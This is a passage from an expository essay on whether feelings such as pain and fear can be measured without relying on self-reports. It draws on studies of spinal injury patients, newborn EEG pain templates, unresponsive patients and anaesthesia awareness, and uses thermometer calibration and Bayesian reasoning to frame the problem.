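If the brain's simulation of the body needs regular practice, feelings should weaken over years without feedback. Guadagni, Carolei and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, found a similar pattern in emotional empathy. Patients who had lived with their injuries longer scored lower, including on direct emotional reactions to positive images. The researchers did not follow individual patients over time, though, so those with older injuries may have differed in other ways. Empathy with people in pictures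 is also quite different from feeling afraid oneself.

Fading over time can't account for Hohmann's main result. The five men with neck injuries had lost the most fear, though they had been injured for only six years on average, compared with about 12 for the men with injuries at the base of the spine, who had lost none. The level of the injury mattered more than the time since it happened, but groups of five are too small to rule out some fading.

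People born without a limb provide a more direct test. Some of them report feeling a phantom of the missing limb, which suggests that the brain can simulate a body part that has never sent it signals. The strict version of the claim about history, that people can simulate only what they have already felt, is therefore probably false. But these people have had other limbs since birth, have watched other people use theirs, and may have learned what a hand is like from the one they do have. Their phantoms are also not necessarily emotional or painful.

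The evidence therefore supports the idea that the brain's simulation can substitute for signals from the body, most firmly for pain and less directly for fear. This plausibly depends in part on whether a person has had those signals in the past. The best study of this would compare people who lost autonomic feedback in infancy with people who lost it as adults, using the same questions and threats.

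None of this evidence supports the claim that feeling requires no body. Someone with a phantom limb still has a beating heart, and a patient with a severed spinal cord still has a working vagus nerve. Damasio doesn't make the claim either. He requires that a brain itself produce the bodily states it maps, and an artificial system that had only ever simulated a body would fail that requirement. No experiment on people or mice can show whether the requirement is correct.

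## Can a measure of feeling be checked without relying on reports?

The spinal patients, SM and the man without an insula could tell researchers what they felt. The instruments have depended on words too. Wager's team trained its pain signature on volunteers' ratings, and Coles and colleagues had their decoders predict self-reports because they thought these came closest to the experience itself. Yet people want such instruments mainly for cases in which a report is missing or suspect, and the reasoning behind that use seems to run in a circle:

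1. Researchers assume that volunteers' reports are mostly right.
2. They record many signals from the body or brain, and keep the combination that best predicts the reports.
3. They call the measure accurate because it also predicts the reports of new volunteers.
4. They apply it to someone who can't give a report, or whose report they doubt, and believe the measure.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, quoted in Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, argued that a variable that matches verbal reports can confirm them only if it is itself an accurate measure of consciousness. He asked how anyone could establish its accuracy without relying on reports.

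Training and testing a decoder on pain ratings is circular, but random errors in the ratings do little harm. Suppose each rating equals the volunteer's pain plus a random error, because she was distracted or pressed the wrong button. Over thousands of trials these errors largely cancel out, so the decoder may end up more accurate than any single rating. Researchers can then use it to question one careless answer while still trusting the answers as a whole. But errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. If all the volunteers described strong pressure as mild pain, the decoder would learn the mistake, and new volunteers who made the same mistake would seem to confirm it.

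A measure that can be used without reports may also have needed them for its validation, which is how researchers establish that it measures what it is supposed to. For example, a sleep researcher can tell from a woman's rapid eye movements that she is probably dreaming, without asking her. But scientists learned to connect this kind of sleep with experience only because people had described their dreams, as Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*.

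### How thermometers came to correct the hand

The philosopher Tim Bayne says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can we measure consciousness* that the ideal test would be "something like a thermometer that you could point at any substance". The first thermometers posed a similar problem, because people had to judge them against their sense of touch. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, traced how researchers got past this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and Michel uses Chang's account as a model for the study of consciousness.

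The earliest temperature instruments were thermoscopes, which showed that something had become hotter or colder but had no numbered scale. Researchers compared them with their own sense of touch. They knew touch could mislead them but had no reason to think it usually did, so they had some reason to trust thermoscopes that agreed with it in ordinary cases.

They could also find cases in which touch was wrong. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The water can't be both, so you can tell without a thermometer that touch is wrong. A thermoscope gives only one reading for the lukewarm water, so it was better than touch where touch gave conflicting results, and as good where touch seemed reliable.

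Later researchers compared thermometers that used air, mercury or various kinds of alcohol in different types of glass. Jean-André De Luc and Henri Victor Regnault tested them without relying on how warm anything felt. De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water, calculated how warm the mixture should be, and looked for the liquid whose reading came closest to that temperature. Regnault distrusted such calculations and checked whether differently built thermometers of the same type agreed across the scale.

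Someone who wanted to build a pain detector in the same way would find a counterpart for each kind of evidence, but a weaker one:

| Evidence for the thermometer | Counterpart for pain | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many people can feel the same water | People report their pain | Only one person can feel each pain |
| Water can't be hot and cold at once | A pain can't be severe and absent at once | It may change between two answers |
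| Different thermometers agree | Brain activity, behaviour and bodily signs agree | All of them may follow the injury rather than the pain |
| Mixing water has predictable results | More heat usually hurts more, and opioids usually help | Researchers learned this from reports, and people vary |

A pain detector also differs from the thermometer more deeply, because it is supposed to detect the sensation itself. The thermometer corrected people's beliefs about the water but not their sensations, since one hand really did feel cold and the other warm. A pain detector could still correct what people say about their sensations, because people forget, exaggerate and choose the wrong words, and they may also be unsure. Asking people what they see works well in everyday life, but Michel notes in *The Old and New Criterion Problems* that experimenters often show things so faintly or briefly that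 volunteers don't know what to answer. It is much harder to imagine what could justify telling an attentive, honest man in agony that he feels no pain.

### Checking reports against performance

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine doubts that researchers can calibrate reports of experience at all. Calibration means checking a measure against an independent standard, but researchers usually say that introspection is their only valid method. Michel replies that a second method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as touch was for checking early thermometers.

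His second method is performance. In a typical experiment, a square or a diamond flashes on a screen and another image quickly covers it. The volunteer says which shape it was, then whether she saw it or guessed, and does this about two thousand times. Researchers measure how well she can tell things apart with a statistic called *d*′. In a simpler task, in which she says whether a faint light appeared, it is:

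*d*′ = *z*(share of lights she detects) − *z*(share of false alarms)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If she says "yes" on 84% of the trials with a light and 16% of the trials without one, *d*′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious woman might say "yes" on only 50% of the trials with a light and 2.3% of the trials without one. Her *d*′ is 0 − (−2), which is also 2, so she is just as good at telling when a light is there, even though she reports fewer of them.

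Michel relies on two modest principles. The better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, and people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. If a large picture of a squirrel stays on the screen for three seconds, performance and reports should agree. They disagree in blindsight, where patients can guess correctly about objects they deny seeing. The second principle suggests that these denials are correct. A method based on reports is therefore better than performance alone if it matches performance in the easy cases and also handles blindsight correctly.

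Michel claims that this kind of calibration is possible, not that anyone has completed it. His second principle is also close to what a sceptic doubts, and *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that his answer falls short. Pain raises a further difficulty because a volunteer can be right or wrong about a square, but someone who correctly picks the hotter of two probes may not find either one painful. Researchers could measure how much she would pay to avoid another burn, but she might pay to protect her skin rather than to avoid pain.

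Another approach is to model how reports are produced. Physicists calculated how magnetic fields and collisions between atoms would affect an atomic clock, then corrected for these effects. To do the same with reports, psychologists would need to know how a feeling becomes a number on a scale. This seems difficult because many things may influence a report. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", and the spinal patients changed their answers after hearing about theories of emotion. A partial model can still help. Researchers know that people who are unsure tend to say they saw nothing, and have developed ways to reduce the effect of this caution.

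### Feelings as natural kinds

Doctors have diagnosed a disease before they had a decisive test for it. Some patients caught hepatitis from blood but did not have the A or B virus, and doctors identified their disease from liver inflammation, the patient's history and the absence of other causes. In 1989 researchers found the virus, now called hepatitis C. A test for its genetic material is more accurate than the signs that led to the virus's discovery.

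Shea and Bayne (2010), in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, propose studying consciousness in the same way. They treat it as a natural kind, a category whose members are alike because of something in their nature. Researchers would look for a cluster of tests that people pass or fail together more often than by chance. If a shared underlying property best explains the cluster, each test is evidence of that property.

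One candidate test uses a tone and a puff of air to the eye. The puff comes while the tone is still playing in delay conditioning, and shortly after the tone stops in trace conditioning. People can learn to blink at the tone either way, but experiments suggest that in trace conditioning they learn only if they are aware that the tone predicts the puff. Shea and Bayne would check whether people who pass this test also pass others, such as tests for brain activity that usually accompanies a report of seeing something.

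Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), propose validating tests in repeated steps. Researchers would start with healthy adults, who can give reports, and keep the tests that agree. They would then try those tests on a similar group, see which still agree with one another, and revise their confidence in each test for both groups before moving to less similar groups. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, question where this process should start. Bayne and colleagues reply that even the tests their critics mention were first validated in humans.

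They prefer this procedure to two alternatives. One is to adapt a test that people already trust, but this wouldn't show why the original deserves trust. The other is to choose a test based on a theory of consciousness, but scientists take at least 22 theories seriously and would need tests of consciousness to find out which is right.

Shea and Bayne consider the objection that the method depends on reports. If a brain signal counts as evidence only because it predicts reports, it seems odd to use it in someone who can't report. They answer that once there is good evidence of an underlying property, it doesn't matter that reports led researchers to it, just as a test for hepatitis C no longer depends on the state of the liver. This is persuasive if the tests keep agreeing when nobody can report. Researchers may have chosen each test because it matched reports, but that wouldn't guarantee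 that the tests agree with one another without reports.

The strategy also works only if the state being measured is a natural kind. Consciousness may be one, and so may pain, which is more specific. If Barrett is right that instances of fear share no bodily or neural nature, researchers will not find a common state underlying fear the way they found a virus underlying hepatitis.

### Could the cluster be unconscious?

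Researchers might find a real cluster of signs that reflects something other than the feeling. A stronger burn causes more nerve activity, a faster heartbeat and a larger brain response, and is also more likely to hurt. Those signs might all depend on the strength of the signal, and still occur together in someone who felt nothing. Trace conditioning may have a similar weakness. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel disputes part of Michel's recent criticism of the field, but finds the criticism convincing against people who infer consciousness in animals from trace conditioning.

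Shea and Bayne reply that the method includes separating consciousness from whatever usually accompanies it, such as wakefulness. For pain, researchers could repeatedly apply the same mild burn, at a level that hurts on only some trials, and keep the markers that change with the pain. They could also discard any marker that appears in people who clearly feel nothing. This would remove many false markers, but not an unconscious process that has accompanied the feeling in everyone tested so far. Researchers would also need to know when someone feels nothing, which usually means relying on that person's report.

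### Unseen faces and a fruit drink

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, looked for positive or negative reactions (affect) that people did not feel. Thirty-nine students rated their thirst, then judged whether each of a series of neutral faces was male or female. Before each one, the computer showed another face for 16 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. In the main part of the experiment, each student was shown eight of these hidden faces, all happy, all neutral or all angry. The students then rated their mood and poured themselves a lemon-lime drink, in either order.

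These are the estimated averages for a thirsty student:

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood, from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. Their mood did not clearly change and, if anything, was slightly worse after the happy faces. Students who weren't thirsty showed no reliable effect. When later asked to pick out hidden faces, students were right 51.6% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

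In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip of the drink and rated it. Thirsty students who did this right after seeing the faces would pay 38 cents for a can if the faces were happy and 10 cents if the faces were angry. Answers to a 20-word mood questionnaire again showed no clear change.

Winkielman and colleagues conclude that a positive or negative reaction can change behaviour without being felt. Barrett disagrees, arguing in "Affective realism", from *How Emotions Are Made*, that people feel the affect and are unaware only of its source and effects. But the students didn't have to know the source of their mood to rate it. To explain the ratings, Barrett would also have to say that the feeling was too faint or brief to report.

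The questionnaires may have missed a brief feeling. The samples were small, and in the second experiment the faces affected the price only when students gave it before rating their mood. By the time these students answered the questionnaire, the feeling might have passed. Other students rated their mood immediately and reported no change, but the faces didn't affect their prices either. The first experiment is stronger evidence because the faces didn't change mood ratings even when students gave them before they drank.

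Another possibility is that the faces changed students' desire for the drink without creating a hidden mood. In the second experiment, the faces changed how much thirsty students wanted to drink and how much they would pay, but not how delicious or sweet they found the drink.

To compare the two main interpretations, researchers could show other students visible faces that change mood just enough for people to report it reliably. If these faces affected drinking less than the hidden faces did, it would be hard to believe that the hidden faces worked through a feeling too weak to report. If the visible faces affected drinking much more, a faint feeling would remain plausible.

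### Experiments without reports

Another problem with relying on reports is that a scan may capture volunteers preparing their answers. In *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, Michel (2017) argues that relying on reports has biased the search for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness. In a no-report experiment, researchers infer what someone is experiencing from another sign, so the person doesn't have to report it.

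In one kind of experiment, researchers show stripes moving left to one eye and stripes moving right to the other. People usually see one set for a few seconds and then the other, and their eyes tend to follow the stripes they see. In one session, volunteers press a button whenever their view changes, and the researchers check that the eye movements match. In another, volunteers just watch, and the researchers use eye movements alone to infer which stripes they see. Brain activity that occurs only in the first session probably comes from the reporting.

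A similar experiment on pain could compare burns that volunteers rate with burns that they only feel, using pupil size or a facial movement to estimate the pain. This would help show which parts of a pain decoder detect the preparation of an answer. But the researchers would trust these measures because they had matched earlier ratings, and would have to assume that they still tracked pain when volunteers stopped giving ratings. Volunteers might also keep judging their pain silently when they weren't asked to rate it.

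### When to believe the report

The footballer who wants to stay on the pitch says that his ankle doesn't hurt. Suppose his doctor could use a brain scan that detects ankle pain with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity, and that it indicates pain. Bayne and colleagues suggest using Bayesian reasoning when two tests disagree, and the doctor can treat the player's denial as one of the tests:

odds of pain = odds beforehand × P(denial, if in pain) / P(denial, if not) × P(positive scan, if in pain) / P(positive scan, if not)

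Suppose the chance of pain was 50% beforehand. If the player has nothing to gain by lying, perhaps 5% of players in pain would deny it, compared with 95% of players without pain. Given his denial and the scan, the odds of pain are then 1 × 0.05/0.95 × 0.93/0.07, or about 0.7, which is a 41% chance. If admitting pain would lose him his place in a final, perhaps 80% of players in pain would deny it, as would all players without pain. The chance of pain is then 91%. His denial and the scan are the same in both cases, but the doctor learns very little from the denial in the second.

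The multiplication works only if the two tests make unrelated errors. The doctor also needs to know how often players in pain deny it, which she might learn from what they admit in confidence or after they retire. She would then be relying partly on other reports to overrule a player's denial.

A doubtful denial of seeing something is easier to overrule when there is a specific reason it might be wrong. Shea and Bayne compare blindsight with the split-brain condition, in which surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Split-brain patients usually deny seeing things on their left but use the information sensibly without prompting, whereas people with blindsight need coaxing to guess. In most people the left half of the brain controls speech, and in split-brain patients it does not receive the image. Their denial may therefore show only that the left half didn't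 see the object.

Brain scans of the two people born unable to feel pain suggested that they were in pain, but their mutation is independent evidence for their reports that they weren't. A doctor who believed the scans would treat them for pain they don't have.

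## Newborns and unresponsive patients

Newborns have the same kinds of nerves and most of the same brain structures as adults, but they can't report what they feel. Early researchers concluded that babies' reactions to injury were reflexes and that pain did not reach the cortex. During the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on babies after giving them a paralysing drug but too little pain relief, as Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) note in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*. They also cite a review which found that newborns in intensive care had an average of 11 painful procedures a day, and that 60% of these newborns received no painkilling drugs.

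### Pinpricks in a scanner

Goksan and colleagues scanned ten healthy babies less than a week old and ten adults while pressing a fine, blunt point against the foot. The maximum force was 128 millinewtons for the babies, about the weight of 13 grams, and four times that for the adults. The adults usually described the sensation as pricking or sharp. The babies pulled their legs away at every level of force, which the adults never did.

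Of the 20 brain regions active in the adults, 18 were also active in the babies, including the thalamus, parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. At a force of 128 millinewtons, 14% of the babies' voxels were active, compared with less than 1% of the adults'. The babies' brains may be more sensitive, or their thinner skin may let more of the signal through.

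Goksan and colleagues conclude that a baby's experience of pain is probably similar to an adult's. The overlap in brain activity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two people born unable to feel pain also showed normal activity in the regions that respond to painful stimuli. The babies' auditory cortex was active too, although the study wasn't designed to test hearing. The researchers attribute this to immature connections in the brain, but it could also mean that the pinprick roused the babies. Activity rose significantly with the force of the pinprick in 11 regions of the adults' brains but in none of the babies'. With ten babies and only three forces, the study could easily have missed such a relationship.

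Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, set out to apply adult pain signatures to newborns. This compares newborn and adult brain activity more closely than counting active regions does, but the signatures' weights still come from adult brains.

### A template for the newborn EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, so researchers can use it beside a baby's cot during a blood test. Hartley, Duff and colleagues (2017), in *Nociceptive brain activity as a measure of analgesic efficacy in infants*, used it to measure the wave that follows a noxious stimulus, one that damages tissue or threatens to. Their template is the typical shape of this wave at the top of the head, between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds after the stimulus. A computer scales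 the template to fit each baby's recording as closely as possible:

recording at time *t* ≈ *m* × template at time *t*

The researchers scaled the baby's score, *m*, so that full-term newborns average 1 after a heel lance, a quick cut made to collect blood.

*Measuring pain in the newborn infant* (Green, 2018), a thesis by one of Hartley's co-authors, describes the tests in detail. Researchers exposed fourteen babies to a flash of light, a tone, a tap on the heel and a pinprick. Only the pinprick produced a score clearly above background activity. This is an important control, because a wave that only reflected surprise should have followed the other stimuli too.

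In another test, the researchers put numbing cream on one foot of each of 12 babies. Pinpricks on the untreated foot produced a clear brain response. The response to pinpricks on the numbed foot was significantly smaller and did not differ reliably from background activity. One baby became too unsettled to finish, and the cream lowered the score in ten of the other 11. But the cream blocks nerves in the skin, so it would reduce the brain's response to injury whether or not the baby could feel pain. The result shows the template measures nociception, which makes it useful for testing whether a local anaesthetic has worked.

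### Later tests of the template

A measure that works in one hospital may fail in another. For *Establishing a standardised approach for the measurement of neonatal noxious-evoked brain activity* (2024), Aspbury, Mansfield and colleagues published their plan in advance, then tested the template on recordings from London and Exeter. In both places, a real heel lance produced a higher score than a harmless imitation. The average difference was 0.88 among 60 babies in London but only 0.31 among 31 in Exeter.

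The researchers had also predicted that the average score for a lance would be between 0.8 and 1.2 at each hospital, with enough certainty to rule out values outside that range. Neither was. The London average was 1.33, and the Exeter average of 0.92 was too uncertain. Nobody had calibrated the equipment between hospitals, and the samples may have been too small. Until researchers resolve this, a doctor can't assume that a score of 1.3 in one hospital means more than 0.9 in another. Aspbury and colleagues also say that the wave is not a direct measure of pain.

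Later research has not settled the matter. In 2025, *Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus* tested whether a program could distinguish the second before a heel lance from the second after it in premature babies. Someone was holding the baby's heel during both seconds, so the program could not succeed just by detecting the touch of a hand, but it could still succeed by detecting any sudden event, painful or not.

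Gunawan, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates*, found 55 studies that recorded EEG in newborns during skin-breaking procedures, with a median of 41 babies per study. They write that brain measures still lack well-established validity, reliability and clinical meaning, and that no clinical pain scale for newborns includes a brain measure. To address this, they are preparing to pool the data from individual babies.

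The bedside scales have a similar problem. More than 40 exist. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted some of them for drug trials only because nothing better is available, according to *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure* (2025), the plan for the pooled analysis. *Reliability and Validity of the Neonatal Pain, Agitation, and Sedation Scale* (2026) reviews one scale in babies on ventilators. Researchers had compared it mainly with other scales, in samples of 30 to 90. Agreement between scales is the kind of evidence Regnault sought from thermometers, but two scales that both count grimaces will agree even if grimaces are a poor guide to pain.

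### From nociception to pain

The argument that newborns feel pain starts with adults, who report pain when a sharp stimulus produces a certain response in the brain. A similar stimulus produces a similar response in newborns, so they probably feel something similar. This inference assumes that the response has the same function in both brains, which it may not, because a newborn's brain is still forming and removing connections.

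*Differential maturation of the brain networks* (Jones, Batalle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pathways needed for the sensory side of pain mature before those for its emotional and evaluative sides. If so, a newborn might register the location and sharpness of a pinprick without minding it as an adult would. Goksan and colleagues likewise suggest that the babies they studied may not have felt some of the unpleasant qualities of adult pain, since the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the insula did not respond.

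But those quiet regions are poor evidence that pain doesn't bother newborns. The patient who had lost much of his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala still felt pain. Damasio also holds that feeling can begin in the brainstem, and the behaviour of children born without most of their cortex suggests he is right. If he is, an immature cortex matters less. So a newborn's immature brain makes it harder to say what she feels, but it doesn't make it likely that she feels nothing.

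The uncertainty is greatest in very premature babies. Green found that the youngest babies she studied, at a gestational age of about 28 weeks (counted from the mother's last period), were as likely to grimace at a harmless touch as at a heel lance. Babies grimaced significantly more at the lance only from about 32 weeks. A younger baby's grimace may therefore be only a reaction to touch, or the baby may find even a touch unpleasant.

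### When the signs disagree

A baby's heart rate may jump while the face stays calm, or an EEG may show a response when neither heart rate nor expression changes. These signs depend on partly separate pathways, and each can appear without the feeling it is taken to indicate or be absent when the baby has that feeling.

| Sign | Why it may appear without pain | Why it may be absent during pain |
|---|---|---|
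| Grimace | The baby may be reacting to touch | Immaturity, brain injury or a drug may prevent the movement |
| Faster heart | Handling, hunger or fever can cause it | The heart may already be fast, or slow to respond |
| Leg withdrawal | The spinal cord can produce it as a reflex | A drug or nerve damage may block it |
| EEG response | The brain may register an injury that the baby doesn't feel | The wave may be too small to see, or the pain may have no sudden start |

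The last problem is serious for a baby recovering from an operation. The template needs an exact starting time, so it can measure the response to a needle but not an ache that lasts all night.

Green compared facial expressions and brain activity in 32 babies who had a heel lance. Eleven showed no grimace long enough to score, and four of those had an EEG response above the threshold. Of the 21 who did grimace, five had no such response. The researchers had set the threshold so that about 20% of background recordings would exceed it. Roughly two of the 11 would therefore have done so by chance, so the four responses do not prove that a baby can be in pain without grimacing. Stress may also weaken the link between brain response and behavior, according to *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* (2017), in which 33 of 49 babies had a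 clear brain response to the lance.

The most troubling disagreement is over sugar water, because nurses often give it for pain. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* (2017) cites a review of 74 studies, with more than 7,000 babies, which suggests that it works for short procedures. But in a randomised trial, it changed neither the brain's response to a heel lance nor the withdrawal of the leg. Sugar may reduce facial expressions of pain without reducing the pain itself, or it may make the pain less unpleasant through a process that the EEG measure doesn't detect. No existing measure can distinguish between these explanations.

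*Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials* found that gentle stroking reduced babies' brain responses but not their leg withdrawal. The paper's reviewers objected that nobody had shown directly that babies with larger brain responses are more sensitive to pain. Even among adults, who can rate their pain, *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (2026) found that EEG patterns follow changes in one person's pain better than they explain differences between people.

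A missing sign should therefore lower a clinician's estimate only a little. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a heel lance hurts a particular baby, which is odds of 4 to 1. Assume that 34% of babies in pain show no grimace, the rate in Green's sample if the lance hurt every baby, and that 90% of babies without pain show none. If this baby doesn't grimace, the odds fall to 4 × 0.34/0.90, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance of pain. The estimate should fall by even less if the baby is very ill, premature or sedated, and so less able to grimace.

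### Following a command without moving

A severe brain injury can leave adults unable to report what they feel. They may have lost consciousness, or they may be awake but unable to move. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months when Owen and colleagues scanned her in 2006. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each instruction produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, which matched the pattern in healthy volunteers.

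The brain can process some speech without awareness, so activity after hearing the word "tennis" would be weak evidence of awareness. But the task requires a patient to understand the instruction, remember it, and keep imagining the right kind of thing until the researchers tell her to stop, then do it again. She is very unlikely to do all this by accident. Doctors call the condition cognitive motor dissociation, because the patient can carry out a mental task but can't show it through movement.

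In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) used fMRI, EEG or both to test whether 353 adults at six centres could follow commands. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) did so on fMRI or EEG. Just over half of those 60 were minimally conscious, meaning they already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Working back from the reported percentages, about 28 of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state (20%) followed commands this way. The study therefore doesn't show that a quarter of patients in a vegetative state are aware, although *Can she hear me?* (2026) gives a figure of up to one in four for them.

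Even that figure may not apply elsewhere. The proportion of patients who passed ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and the centres used different tasks and recruitment methods. Many patients had survived for months and had access to a specialist hospital.

A patient who fails the test may still be able to follow commands. Of the other 112 patients, all of whom *could* follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed. In earlier checks, between 70% and 100% of healthy volunteers passed, so the test misses some people with no injury. A patient may fail because they fall asleep, lose concentration or have damage to the parts of the brain that handle language. The researchers also used strict analyses to avoid false positives, which makes false negatives more common. fMRI and EEG results seldom agreed more often than expected by chance.

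Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient is aware and can follow commands. If 62% of such patients fail the test, and everyone else fails it too, then a failure reduces the chance only to about 21%:

0.3 × 0.62 / (0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7) ≈ 0.21

Passing the test is much stronger evidence of awareness, but it is little help in identifying pain or distress. A woman who imagines tennis when asked has heard the request and acted on it, but her brain activity would look much the same whether she was comfortable, in agony or terrified. A doctor could ask her to imagine tennis for "yes" and her home for "no", then ask whether she is in pain. A reliable answer would be a self-report made through brain activity instead of speech.

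Pain also doesn't require the abilities that the test measures. Newborns can feel pain, but they would all fail the test because they don't understand the instruction. A patient who has lost language could likewise fail the test and still feel pain from a pressure sore.

### Paralysed under anaesthesia

During an operation, an anaesthetist may give one drug to remove consciousness, another to reduce the body's response to injury and a third to paralyse the muscles. If the first drug fails, the third prevents the patient from moving or speaking to show that she is conscious. Anaesthetists can still watch her heart rate and blood pressure, and some use a nociception monitor, which turns readings such as pulse, sweating or pupil size into a score for how strongly the body is reacting to the surgery.

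That score can rise in someone who feels nothing, because reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem continue without consciousness. In *Effects of sedation on subjective perception of pain intensity*, a preliminary study, people reported less pain when doctors deepened their sedation with propofol or midazolam, but their autonomic responses to the painful stimulus stayed the same. A monitor based on those responses would not have detected the change. However, deep sedation may also make people worse at describing pain, which could partly explain the lower reports.

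The isolated-forearm test, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, checks for awareness more directly. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one of the patient's arms so that the drug can't reach the hand. She then asks the patient to squeeze that hand. According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026), 393 of 1,131 patients in 22 studies (35%) responded at some point during anaesthesia. *General Anesthesia* reports 5% just after the breathing tube goes in. The rate probably depends on the drugs, the dose and when the patient is asked, but both figures show that a patient can look unconscious and still follow a command. Asking patients afterwards misses many of these episodes because they often forget them. Cannon's ether patients may have forgotten in the same way.

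A squeeze doesn't show that the surgery hurts, since the patient may also have had a strong painkiller. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) points out that patients in these studies move the free hand only when asked, not spontaneously to raise the alarm. This could mean that they are not in distress, or that the drugs have removed the ability to start an action but not the ability to respond to a request. Asking patients to squeeze again if they are in pain would help, but the second squeeze would be a self-report.

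A patient who doesn't squeeze when asked may still be conscious. If she is dreaming, she has experiences but no contact with her surroundings, so she would not hear the request. She might be frightened in the dream, and neither the forearm test nor the nociception monitor would detect her fear.

### Treating pain without proof

A nurse about to cut a baby's heel has to decide whether to give pain relief before anyone knows whether the cut will hurt. If she wrongly assumes that the baby feels nothing, the baby suffers, perhaps many times a day, and there may be lasting effects. *Synchronous brain activity in newborn infants and their mothers* (2026) cites research linking a greater number of painful procedures after birth to differences in brain development and to later problems with sensory processing. However, sicker babies have more procedures, so their illness could explain some of this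 link.

If a clinician wrongly assumes that a baby is in pain, the harm depends on the treatment. Numbing cream can irritate the skin and takes half an hour or more to work. An opioid can slow a baby's breathing. In an adult with a brain injury, it may also make the patient too drowsy to pass tests that could show awareness.

Let *p* be the chance of pain, *b* the net benefit of treating someone who is in pain, and *h* the harm of treating someone who isn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if:

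*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

which is the same as:

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

Suppose relieving the pain of a heel lance is worth 19 times as much as the cream's harm to a baby who didn't need it. The threshold is then 1/20, so the nurse should use the cream if the chance of pain is above 5%. If an opioid's benefit is only twice its harm, the threshold is 33%. With a 20% chance of pain, the nurse should use the cream and withhold the opioid. These values are invented. The formula requires a judgment about how to weigh a baby's pain against a risk to her breathing, and people will disagree about that.

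A scientist who claims that a certain EEG wave is a sign of felt pain needs much more than a 5% chance of being right, perhaps 95%. If she is wrong, other researchers may use the wave to test painkillers, and doctors may then give babies drugs that shrink the wave without relieving the pain. The nurse can use the cream and still agree with the scientist that nobody has proved the baby feels pain.

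A low threshold for treating pain doesn't lower the standard for showing that a treatment works. Cochrane's *Topical anaesthesia for needle-related pain in newborn infants* found only eight trials of numbing creams, with 506 babies. If a treatment doesn't relieve pain, its benefit *b* is zero or less, and giving it isn't justified even when the baby is certainly in pain. With sugar water, the nurse's difficulty is therefore mainly in judging whether a calmer face means less pain, rather than whether the baby is in pain.

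## Animals and machines

Unlike a newborn, which has an immature human brain, a trout will never be able to describe pain and has no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. A crab has no neocortex or spinal cord, and its nervous system consists of clusters of nerve cells joined by cords. A measure that researchers developed on people may mean something different in these animals, or nothing at all.

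Suppose 80% of people with a sore spot rub it, and 8% of people rub the same spot when it isn't sore. Seeing someone rub it then multiplies the odds of pain by ten. Researchers can measure these rates because people say whether they are in pain. With trout, they can count how often an uninjured fish rubs its lips, but not how often a fish would rub them after an injury it didn't feel. If it would rub them just as often as after an injury it did feel, the rubbing is evidence of injury but not of pain.

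### Stronger signs than a flinch

Pulling away from something harmful is weak evidence of felt pain because it doesn't require a brain. A person with a complete spinal cord injury may have a leg that jerks away from a pinprick they can't feel. Stress hormones are also weak evidence, because cortisol rises during exercise as well as after an injury, and surgery can raise it in patients under general anaesthesia.

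Rubbing or licking a wound is better evidence of pain, because the animal has to locate the injury and often keeps responding after the cause has gone. But even this doesn't require the brain. A frog will wipe acid off its back with a hind foot after a surgeon has cut the connection between its brain and spinal cord.

A trade-off is harder to explain as a reflex, because a fixed reflex would produce the same response each time. If an injured animal tolerates more harm when it is hungry, or when fleeing would expose it to a predator, its nervous system must be weighing the injury against other needs.

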